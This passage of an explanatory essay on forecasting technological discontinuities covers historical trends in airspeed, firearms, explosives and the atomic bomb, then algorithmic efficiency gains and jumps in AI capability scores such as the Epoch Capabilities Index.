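This hyperbola reaches orbital speed a few months before it reaches infinite speed, so a curve of this general shape could have produced Stine's date. Stine's date for Mach 2 was wrong too, and replacing it with the date of Crossfield's flight, November 1953, moves the date of infinite speed to about 1960. A forecaster could have got many different dates from such curves by choosing different data points.

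According to Stine, the Air Force officers drew the curve to convince people that space flight was becoming real and that the Air Force should act. They may have known about American missile projects, one of which went back to 1946. If they did predict 1957, they may have chosen a curve that agreed with what they already expected.

### How fast forecast errors grow

A few famous hits and misses are weak evidence of how well trend forecasting works in general. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested it more systematically in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using historical cost data for 53 technologies. They repeatedly forecast later costs from the data up to some past year, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

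In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. A shock permanently moves the starting point for later years, so the cost has no tendency to return to an old trend line. If the shocks in different years are independent, the typical error of a forecast, in logarithmic terms, is:

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of one year's shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the square root comes from shocks between now and the forecast date. The second comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. A small error in that rate repeats every year, so the second term dominates once the forecast covers more years than the data.

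Farmer and Lafond's full model also lets one year's shock carry over into the next. They found that forecast errors for very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution once adjusted for each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast. A forecaster can therefore use other technologies to judge how wrong a forecast is likely to be.

From 1920 to 1959, the year-end airspeed record grew by an average of 5.3% a year, and K was about 7.3%. With these values, the simpler formula gives a typical error of about 20% six years ahead, a factor of 1.4 seventeen years ahead, and a factor of 2.7 sixty-seven years ahead.

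The 1965 record was well within this range, and the 1976 record was only about one and a half typical errors below the forecast. The 1976 record still stands. By about 1984 it was more than two typical errors below the forecast, and by 2026 it is more than three below, an outcome with a probability of roughly one in a thousand under the model.

This test is unfair to Farmer and Lafond in one respect, because they studied costs, while airspeed records measure the best performance achieved at any price. Manufacturers always have a reason to cut costs, but interest in faster aircraft can disappear. The formula describes how far a growing trend may deviate, but it assumes that the average growth rate stays the same, and the airspeed data of 1959 did not reflect the heat at Mach 6 or the arrival of spy satellites.

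## Guns, explosives and the atomic bomb

Air forces lost interest in faster jets, but armies have kept paying for better weapons for as long as there are records. Most weapons trends are slow and uneven, but the trend for explosives contains the clearest jump in AI Impacts' data. Explosives took about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight, and then in 1945 the atomic bomb raised power per unit of weight more than 2,000-fold.

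### Breech-loading rifles

A soldier loads a muzzle-loading gun by pushing the powder and bullet down the barrel from the front. A breech-loader opens at the back, so a soldier can reload it faster and while lying down. Someone suggested breech-loading to AI Impacts as a possible jump in the strength of armies. AI Impacts' *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020) examines the question briefly, considers only firing rate, and finds a discontinuity in that rate unlikely.

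The best early candidate is the Ferguson rifle, a breech-loader that British troops used in America in 1777. It fired about six rounds a minute, while a well-trained soldier could fire an ordinary musket about four times a minute. American Battlefield Trust's *A Glossary of Small Arms Across Three Wars* lists the Ferguson at seven rounds a minute and says only about 200 existed. The rifle was expensive, and its wooden stock tended to break. No army made breech-loaders standard until 1841, when Prussia adopted its needle gun, which also fired about six rounds a minute.

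On a slow trend, an increase from four rounds a minute to six can represent many years of progress. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, list a gun of 1455 that fired once a minute and a British musket of 1722 that fired three times. At that growth rate, about 0.4% a year, going from four to six would take almost a century. The main argument against a jump is therefore that other weapons could already fire as fast. German gunmakers were building revolvers in the late sixteenth century, though these were too costly and awkward to spread widely. Kott and colleagues also list the longbow of 1180 at five arrows a minute, so the fastest infantry weapons had gained little in more than six centuries.

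Breech-loading made a bigger difference to rifles than to muskets. A rifle's grooved barrel spins the bullet, which makes it more accurate, but the bullet must fit tightly, so forcing it down from the front was slow. Breech-loading gave soldiers a rifle's accuracy without the slow reloading. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, counts the change as a large and perhaps surprising improvement in the reloading speed of single-shot guns. AI Impacts leaves open the possibility that a measure combining accuracy with firing rate would have jumped.

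### The Paris Gun

In March 1918, the German army began shelling Paris from about 75 miles away. To travel that far, the shells climbed to about 42 kilometres (26 miles). AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) calculates that the gun put the altitude record 227 years ahead of its trend, and Grace includes this jump among her ten large robust discontinuities.

Grace gives the previous record as around one mile, but this can't be right for all man-made objects, because her team's own data includes a balloon that reached 7,280 metres (4.5 miles) in 1803. So the gun raised the record at most sixfold, not twenty-five-fold. The team also says it may have missed enough gradual progress between 1893 and 1918 to remove the jump, though it thinks this unlikely. Weather balloons are an obvious candidate, since by 1902 unmanned balloons had climbed high enough for scientists to discover the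 stratosphere, which begins at around 11 kilometres.

Balloons also produced two larger jumps in the same data, in 1784 and 1803, each of more than a thousand years. Grace doesn't count these as robust because the earlier trend depends on guesses about how high ancient kites flew and how far debris rose when a gunpowder store exploded in 1280.

The Paris Gun was a poor weapon. Its shells were small, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Military Historia's *Paris Gun* estimates that it fired about 350 shells and caused less physical damage than one might expect. Its main purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that a gun with this reach may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building, much as shipbuilders before Brunel could have built larger ships than owners wanted. The record altitude of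 its shells was a side effect of the gun's range, not a goal of the German army. A measure that nobody is trying to improve can stay low for a long time and then jump when somebody wants something related to it.

### Kott's eight centuries of small arms

Alexander Kott, a scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has tried to find a steadier trend by combining several features of a weapon into one score. Single features of infantry weapons change irregularly. The energy of a projectile, for example, has risen and fallen over the centuries without following any simple curve. Kott and colleagues collected data on more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles, and arrived at this formula:

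score = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × V² × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

V is the projectile's speed in metres a second, D the effective range in metres, M the projectile's mass in kilograms and R the number of shots a minute. They then fitted a curve to the scores:

log₁₀(score) = 1 + 8.27 × 10⁻⁶ × (year − 1200)²

The growth rate rises steadily on this curve. The score's doubling time is about 180 years around 1300, 30 years around 1800 and 22 years today. The next table shows the results of both formulas for some of the weapons in the data.

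| Year | Weapon | Shots a minute | Effective range (m) | Score | Score on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1180 | Longbow | 5 | 75 | 29 | 10 |
| 1350 | Handgonne, an early firearm | 0.5 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| 1455 | Harquebus | 1 | 50 | 70 | 34 |
| 1595 | Wheel-lock musket | 1 | 75 | 690 | 195 |
| 1722 | Brown Bess musket | 3 | 75 | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| 1870 | Berdan rifle | 7 | 270 | 21,000 | 52,000 |
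| 2008 | M27 assault rifle | 700 | 550 | 1.1 million | 2.5 million |

The curve accounts for 95.5% of the variation in the logarithm of the scores, but almost any rising curve would account for most of it, because the scores rise by a factor of tens of thousands. Individual weapons often differ from the curve by a factor of two or three. The wheel-lock musket reached its score about 75 years before the curve did, so it would count as a moderate discontinuity if one treated the curve as the earlier trend. The early firearm scored only a sixth as much as the longbow, which fits Korzekwa's observation that the first version of a technology is usually poor.

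Combining features smooths the trend, partly because a weapon that is weak in one respect is often strong in another. But Kott and colleagues also chose the exponents to make the score grow regularly. They fitted the exponents and the growth curve together, so a different assumption about growth produces a different score. When they assumed ordinary exponential growth, firing rate received an exponent of only 0.02, compared with 0.39 in the formula above. They call the score a "Figure of Regularity" and leave open whether it measures performance. Its regular growth is therefore weak evidence that the usefulness of weapons grew smoothly.

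A better test is whether the method can forecast weapons that were not used to fit it. Kott and colleagues fitted the weights using only data available in 1800, and again using only data available in 1900, and compared the forecasts with later weapons. The average error was about 11%. This appears to be the error in the logarithm. If so, a typical forecast for a modern rifle would be wrong by a factor of four or five. That is respectable for a forecast a century or two ahead, but they chose the shape of the curve knowing the whole history.

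Kott (2020), in *Toward universal laws of technology evolution*, extends the approach to everything from archers to tanks between 1300 and 2015. The score is based on each system's mass, speed, range, crew, rate of fire and projectile energy, according to the U.S. Army's *Army research uncovers law-like progression of weapons technologies* (2019). The Dupuy Institute's *Technological Advancement Lessons from History?* (2020) describes Kott's work as largely an update of a graph by the military historian Trevor Dupuy.

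The most important part of this score is the energy a weapon system can direct at a target per minute and per kilogram of its own weight. In War on the Rocks' *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott says this energy doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards, a lasting rise in the growth rate from about 1.2% to 4.7% a year. The small-arms data shows a similar change, since two exponentials that meet in 1832 fit it slightly better than the smooth curve does.

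Kott argues that new technologies keep the trend steady. Each kind of weapon improves quickly and then levels off, and without a successor the whole curve would flatten. Aircraft followed the same pattern when jets replaced propeller planes. But he admits to "a fair amount of scatter", and Defense One's *This Formula Predicts Soldier Firepower in 2050* (2019) reports his warning that the model cannot predict advances such as directed-energy weapons. His data covers only direct-fire weapons, which soldiers aim at targets they can see. This excludes bombs dropped from aircraft, including the atomic bomb, the only weapon that would have been thousands of times above the curve.

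### Explosive power by weight

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of it. Gunpowder scores about 0.5. The most powerful explosive before the atomic bomb scored about 2, and according to Korzekwa the last 20% of that improvement took a century. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945 scored about 4,500. This figure slightly understates the change, because it includes the weight of the whole bomb, while the figures for conventional explosives leave out the casing.

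AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years. Grace's rounded figures give a similar answer:

growth rate = ln(2 / 0.5) / 1,000 years = 0.139% a year

size in years = ln(4,500 / 2) / 0.00139 = about 5,600

This jump is large on every curve that fits the earlier record reasonably well, whereas the size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depended heavily on the choice of curve.

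| Curve | Size of the 1945 jump in years |
|---|---|
| Linear over a thousand years | about 3 million |
| Exponential over a thousand years | about 5,600 |
| Exponential over the last century | about 4,200 |
| Hyperbola without the cube | about 330 |

The cubed hyperbola that removed most of the *Great Eastern*'s lead would reduce this jump to about 16 years. But on that curve, explosives would have almost doubled in power between 1845 and 1945, and their power actually rose by only 20%.

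Growth was also much faster after the jump. Korzekwa reports that by 1960 some nuclear devices released a thousand times as much energy for their weight as the first one. That is growth of about 58% a year, compared with less than 0.2% a year before 1945.

### Cost for the same explosive energy

The atomic bomb looks very different if one measures the price of explosive energy. AI Impacts collected these estimates, in 2014 dollars.

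| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, extra cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, including the whole project | $111,000 |
| US plan for 3,000 weapons, about 2013 | $400 |

By these figures, the first atomic bombs were more expensive than ordinary explosives, even without their share of the development costs. But the evidence is thin. The $16,800 comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the material, so a finished conventional bomb would have cost more. AI Impacts found no long record of explosive prices, so it could not measure a discontinuity. It concludes only that the atomic bomb did not clearly improve on the cost of explosives, and so was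 unlikely to have been surprisingly cheap.

Energy per dollar also leaves out the cost of reaching the target. A large American bomber of 1945 could carry about ten tons of ordinary bombs, so delivering 20,000 tons would have taken around 2,000 flights instead of one. But one huge explosion does less damage than the same energy spread over many smaller ones, because it wastes much of its force on whatever is closest. A fair comparison would measure the total cost of a given amount of destruction, which these estimates don't do.

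AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* proposes a general explanation for the contrast. People search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find many small ones, so those measures improve steadily. Armies care more about the cost of explosives than about their power by weight. The atomic bomb gives this idea some support, but with so few prices to compare, the similar cost could be a coincidence.

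### Four proposed causes

Grace lists four features of the bomb that could help explain the jump. The first is a new source of energy. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons split atomic nuclei, where the forces are far stronger, so the same mass of material can yield millions of times as much energy. AI Impacts thinks this gap is the main reason the jump was so large. It adds that the same gap exists between chemical and nuclear fuels, so the density at which people can store energy might also jump one day.

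The second is a threshold. When a nucleus splits, it releases particles that can split others, but in a small piece of material too many of these escape and the reaction dies out. Below a certain amount, called the critical mass, there is no nuclear explosion. This explains why nobody could start with a tiny, cheap bomb and gradually scale it up, but not why the jump was a factor of thousands, because a threshold can also separate two technologies of similar performance, as it did with sail and steam on the Atlantic.

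Third, physicists realised late that a bomb was possible. In December 1938, scientists in Germany discovered that uranium nuclei could split, and the first test explosion followed in July 1945. AI Impacts notes that only a few years before the bomb's use, even physicists generally thought it impossible. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* argues that if governments had known for decades that a bomb was possible but required an enormous investment, they could have waited until it was just worth the price. The United States instead started almost as soon as it realised that a bomb was feasible, which suggests that a bomb was worth building even before the discovery.

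The cost estimates are a problem for this argument. If atomic bombs had been worth building long before 1939, the first ones should have been a bargain, but per ton of TNT equivalent they apparently were not. The American government probably built them because it wanted a single aircraft to be able to destroy a city and feared that Germany would get the bomb first, not because it wanted cheap explosive energy.

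The last cause is the size of the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs. It cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars, and about 90% of that went on factories and producing the nuclear material. Research on explosives had presumably never received anything close to this. The money probably brought the bomb forward by years, but it could not have produced such a jump with chemical explosives, which were limited by the energy in chemical bonds. The government spent the money because physicists had told it about the energy and the critical mass, so the four causes are not independent.

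### Why no weak prototype came first

The atomic bomb is the clearest exception Korzekwa knows to his rule that first versions have little practical value. He attributes this to the Manhattan Project's need to produce a usable weapon quickly and in secret, with extremely scarce nuclear material. The team therefore solved many practical problems before it tested anything. Korzekwa thinks that without these constraints, it would have been easier to build at least one test device first, which would probably have been useless as a weapon. The scientists' estimates of the explosion's size varied widely, and some expected the bomb to fail completely.

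Critics reply that nuclear physics dictated the size of the jump in explosive power. Producing enough fissile material was the hardest part of the project, and a team that had enough for one explosion would have saved almost nothing by deliberately building a weaker device. They add that the simpler of the two bombs used in 1945 was heavy and inefficient, as one would expect of a prototype, yet still vastly more powerful than any conventional bomb.

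Korzekwa accepts that this last point is fair, but he thinks the less useful device would probably have been bigger and heavier rather than weaker, perhaps too heavy for an aircraft. He compares the bomb with the laser, which he thinks had at least as large a physical advantage over other light sources. The first laser was still of little use, because experiments were cheap and nobody needed it to work well the first time.

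The two sides are partly explaining different things. If the first nuclear device had been as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb but ten times as heavy, it would have scored 450 instead of 4,500 and been about 3,900 years ahead of the earlier trend instead of 5,600. A device a hundred times as heavy would still have been more than 2,000 years ahead. So the critics are right that physics is enough to explain a very large jump in power by weight, whatever the project's circumstances. Scarcity, secrecy and haste help to explain why the first device was so close to a weapon that an aircraft could carry, and why Hiroshima was destroyed only three weeks after the first test.

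The critics also think that a forecaster should have studied atoms rather than trends in explosives. By comparing the measured mass of a uranium atom with the masses of the lighter atoms it splits into, physicists could calculate how much energy the split would release. The calculation gives the right scale for the jump in explosive power, which no curve fitted to earlier explosives could have done. But nobody knew how to split uranium until fission was discovered in 1938, so a forecaster could not have used the calculation to work out whether a bomb was six or sixty years away.

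## Progress in algorithms

An algorithm is a list of steps for solving a problem. Unlike a ship, aircraft or bomb, it doesn't have to be manufactured, so a programmer who learns of a better one can often start using it the same day. AI depends on algorithms as well as chips, so if algorithms improve much less evenly than machines do, the history of machines is a poor guide to AI.

### The value of a better sorting method

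Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a given result needs, apart from any improvement in the chips. For example, a simple way to sort a list of n items is to compare each item with nearly every other one, which takes about n² steps. A more efficient method, merge sort, repeatedly splits the list in half, then merges the pieces in order. It takes about n × log₂ n steps, where log₂ n is the number of times you can halve n before reaching 1 (about 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million).

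| Items in the list | Steps with the simple method | Steps with merge sort | Gain | Equivalent progress in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | 100 times | 13 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | about 20 million | 50,000 times | 31 years |

The last column assumes that chips double in speed every two years. On a computer that does a billion steps a second, merge sort cuts the time to sort a million items from about 17 minutes to a fiftieth of a second. For a thousand items, even the simple method takes only a thousandth of a second, so few people would notice the improvement. Because the gain from a new algorithm can depend on the size of the problem, it is hard to express it as a single number of years of chip progress.

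### A survey of 113 problems

For *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for algorithms that solve important problems exactly. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, such as sorting. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it made the number of steps grow more slowly as the problem gets bigger, as merge sort did. By this standard, the average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

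Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because the first known method needed too many steps to be practical. How much the rest improved depended heavily on problem size.

| Problem size (n) | Median family's yearly gain | Families that improved faster than chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
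| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

These yearly averages don't show that algorithms, unlike chips, had large, infrequent improvements. For example, one family of algorithms finds the best way to arrange data in a search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly. The obvious method takes exponentially many steps. In 1971 Donald Knuth found one that takes about n³ steps, and the same year two other researchers found one that takes about n log n. Nobody had beaten that by the time of the survey, so the family made all its progress in a single year.

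Another family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list whose numbers have the largest sum. Between 1977 and 1982, researchers reduced the number of steps from n³ to n², then to n log n, and finally to n. For a list of a million numbers, these improvements cut the number of steps by factors of a million, 50,000 and 20. No further gain of this kind is possible, because any method has to read the whole list. Progress also slowed across the survey. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in each later decade, perhaps because some algorithms were already optimal and the easier discoveries had already been made.

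The survey's definition of an improvement makes progress look more uneven than it was for users. A programmer who makes a sorting program 20% faster adds nothing to the record, however often this happens. Some algorithms in such a record are useless in practice. A famous 1990 method for multiplying matrices has such high fixed overhead that Sherry and Thompson know of no working version. In the 65% of algorithm families for which they could count the actual steps, they found that this kind of overhead did not usually cancel out the gains.

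A bigger limitation for forecasting AI is that the survey leaves out methods that give approximate answers. Neural networks that recognise faces or predict the next word give such answers, so these 113 families are better evidence about software in general than about AI.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace studied areas closer to AI, including chess, factoring large numbers and machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. The algorithmic gains also tended to be incremental, and formed a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years.

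Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from what they measured. Grace mostly followed the performance of working programs, which contain many methods and benefit from small refinements, while Sherry and Thompson followed the best known method for one precisely defined problem. Her data was noisy, however. Summarising her results, AI Impacts notes that progress was inconsistent on some optimisation problems and had recently sped up on some vision tasks. Her study also ends before most of the modern boom in neural networks.

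### Chess programs and AlexNet

AI Impacts later measured two AI trends by the same rule it used for ships and explosives. For chess it used Elo ratings, a scale on which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. It finds a four-year discontinuity in 2008, though AI Impacts gives a slightly different year and size elsewhere.

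Programs went from much weaker than the world champion to much stronger during those years, so a computer can overtake the best humans at a task without any sudden jump in the ratings. But the ratings reflect better hardware as well as better algorithms, because a faster computer lets the same program examine more moves.

AI Impacts' other AI trend is image recognition. AlexNet, a neural network, won the annual ImageNet competition in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks. The judges counted an error when the right label was missing from a program's five best guesses. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points. AlexNet's was 16.4%:

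size in years = (25.8 − 16.4) / 2.4 − 1 = about 3

Measuring percentage changes in the error rate instead puts AlexNet about four years ahead of the earlier trend, and AI Impacts also estimates a lead of only a few years. But that trend consists of two points, and on the straight-line measure, even a program that made no errors in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years ahead, just short of the ten years needed for a moderate discontinuity. The absence of a ten-year jump is therefore almost no evidence that image recognition improved smoothly.

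### How fast training gets cheaper

For more recent AI, researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model to a given level of performance. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

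Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, warns that such results depend on the target researchers choose. An older method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the newer method looks only slightly better. The older method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case the newer method appears to account for nearly all the progress.

The best-known estimate for language models, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls roughly threefold each year. The researchers started from an existing formula for how a model's prediction errors fall as its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its amount of training text increase. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying both quantities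 by factors that grow exponentially over time, and fitted the growth rates to data on past models. Because they assumed that these rates were constant, the estimate can't show whether progress was smooth or sudden.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get about sixfold a year. They combine results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one ability score per model, and assume that:

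score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To separate the two, they used three families of Llama models, which Meta had trained at several sizes. They assumed that models within a family shared the same methods, so differences in score came from compute. This gave an average k of 0.168. They then calculated that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models:

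yearly gain = exp(0.297 / 0.168) = about 6

The result is very sensitive to k. The yearly gain is about fourfold with the Llama 2 family's k of 0.20, and about twentyfold with the Llama 3.1 family's k of 0.12. When k is low, extra compute helps little, so more of the improvement must come from better methods. Allowing for statistical uncertainty as well, Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

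MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports an even higher figure, but for a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to reach an ability falls after some model has reached it. For each of a series of scores on a widely used index of AI ability, the paper draws a line through the successive models that reached that score with less training compute than any before. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 57-fold.

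Matching an existing model's ability can be much easier than reaching that ability first. A large model can produce training material for a small one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case in which the small model kept 97% of the large model's ability with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the large model. A developer trying to reach a new level of ability has no better model to learn from, so a 60-fold yearly gain in catching up does not imply a 60-fold gain at the frontier.

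The lines also rest on very few models. MIRI's results for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. One critic of the study objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The author reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold instead of 57-fold, with the median unchanged, and the critic withdrew the claim. The author and the critic then both predicted a fall of roughly 13-fold over the following year for one score. The critic still thought the method exaggerates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

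Epoch AI gives an example of how unreliable such lines can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Fivefold efficiency gains every month would compound to an implausible 244-million-fold gain in a year. Anson Ho, lead researcher on the threefold and sixfold estimates, now guesses that the true figure is around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. His estimate covers all stages of training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason, for which little public data exists.

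### Improvements that need more computing

Researchers can't easily tell from finished models which methods produced a gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations. They wanted to explain the estimated threefold yearly gain, which implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, the innovations they tested produced less than a tenfold gain in total. Adding generous estimates for other innovations, taken from earlier research, still gave a total of less than a hundredfold.

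They traced much of the missing gain to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most modern language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, much as merge sort's advantage grows with the length of the list. In their experiments, a transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one.

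They then extended these curves to the amount of compute that developers were using in 2023. At that scale, an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Rebalancing the size of a model against the amount of text it learns from would multiply efficiency by another 3.7. All the innovations together would multiply it by 3,360, and these two account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is "more punctuated" than a smooth exponential suggests, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design.

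This conclusion depends on a very long extrapolation. The experiments used transformers of at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure extends the results across several orders of magnitude in compute, so a small error in the slope of a curve becomes a large error in the estimate. The paper also acknowledges that better settings might have made the LSTM scale well, since researchers have put far more effort into tuning transformers. The tests leave out improvements in data and in later training, both of which may have contributed a lot.

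If they are right, even a steady yearly rate can be misleading. Suppose developers invent nothing new and just keep training larger models of one kind, a transformer in which only some parts work on each word. The efficiency of these models compared with an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, entirely because the transformer's advantage grows as developers use more compute. But the models are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

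*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and illustrates it with a deliberately extreme model:

ability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is whichever is smaller. If both start at 10, ability is 100. Raising only A to 100 changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Raising only T to 100 gives 1,000, and raising both gives 10,000. If ability worked this way, a brilliant new algorithm would produce a gradual improvement as developers bought more chips. The paper offers another explanation for the finding. Researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scales because compute was growing, and might have looked for other kinds if compute had been fixed.

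In a more recent experiment, much of the progress came from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Over that period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while the 2025 text came from a far larger part of the internet, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency include gains from better text, even though text is not an algorithm.

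The separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 improved efficiency by only about 15-fold over six years, or 57% a year. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found that innovations whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold gave only 7.9-fold together. Estimates that multiply many separate improvements are therefore likely to be too high.

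Patel and Han's figure of 57% a year is far below threefold a year, and they give several reasons why it may be too low for large models. Many design changes mattered mainly because they stopped big training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't show up in small experiments. On the other hand, careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality.

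### Are gains in software more uneven?

How many years of progress the transformer represents depends on the trend it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017 models. If efficiency was already tripling every year, that is about four years of progress, too little for even a moderate discontinuity. But the threefold trend includes the transformer's own contribution. All the innovations in their reconstruction except the two large ones together improved efficiency by a factor of only about 2.6 over eleven years, or 9% a year. At that rate, the transformer's gain equals about 50 years of progress. Many of the smaller innovations came after 2017, so the 9% rate is not a true pre-transformer trend, but it shows how much of an apparently steady rate could come from one idea.

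On a trend this fast, even a moderate discontinuity is almost impossible. If training gets three times cheaper each year, a method that made it a thousand times cheaper overnight would equal only about six years of progress.

Individual algorithms seem to improve more unevenly than chips. It is less clear that they improve more unevenly than machines in general, since the size of the largest ship and the power of the strongest explosive also changed little for long periods and then rose suddenly. Complete AI programs have probably improved more smoothly than the methods inside them, because developers combine many methods and keep adding data and computing power. The evidence for this is still limited, because although the chess ratings cover 34 years, the image-recognition trend covers only two, and the threefold estimate for language models is based on an assumption of smooth progress.

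## AI capability scores measured the same way

Since AI Impacts measured chess and image recognition, researchers have tested well over a hundred language models, and two groups have turned the results into records long enough to measure for jumps. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete. AI Impacts' rule for sizing a jump works on both records, but AI improves so quickly that most jumps are measured in months.

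### The first reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It combines easy tests with hard ones so that a weak model from 2023 can be compared with a strong one from 2026. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixed it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 scores 126.2 (March 2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 (June 2024) and o1-preview 135.8. What follows is simple arithmetic on those scores, using the rule for linear trends:

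growth = (130.0 − 126.2) / 1.27 years = 3.0 points a year

size in years = (135.8 − 130.0) / 3.0 − 0.23 = about 1.7

o1-mini, a smaller model released the same day, scored 136.6, which makes the jump two years. In an earlier edition of the table, the scores are slightly different and o1-preview's jump is about 1.4 years.

The scores themselves are a bigger source of doubt. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score was at the bottom of that range, models had been gaining about 7 points a year, and o1-preview was only seven months ahead of that trend. If it was at the top, models had not improved in fifteen months, and o1-preview's jump was infinitely large by AI Impacts' rule.

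Those fifteen months were also unusually slow. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for much more than three months. A trend that starts at such an exceptional model will look flat at first. The best score had been rising by 8.3 points a year since December 2021, and o1-preview was only about half a year ahead of that longer trend.

The o1-preview model was also not clearly outside the earlier trend. Epoch AI fitted a line to the record-setting non-reasoning models, and its 90% prediction interval for the next such record in mid-September 2024 runs from 127.4 to 137.8, which includes the scores of both of OpenAI's new models. The first reasoning model above the interval was the full version of o1, which scored 142.7 in December, when the top of the interval was about 139. That put o1 about sixteen months ahead of the fitted line. In September,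 there was still good reason to wait for another result before announcing a jump.

### A jump and a faster trend

The index has also risen faster since about April 2024. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that growth increased from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which it describes as a 90% acceleration. The size and date of the change are both uncertain. The 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

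This method could not have found a jump, because Epoch required the two lines to meet, so any sudden gain had to appear as faster growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed that restriction. It compared eight curves, including an exponential and a hyperbola, by fitting each to the data available at some past date and checking its forecasts against later models. On three of four measures of ability, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves forecast almost as well on each measure, so the exact shape of the acceleration is still uncertain.

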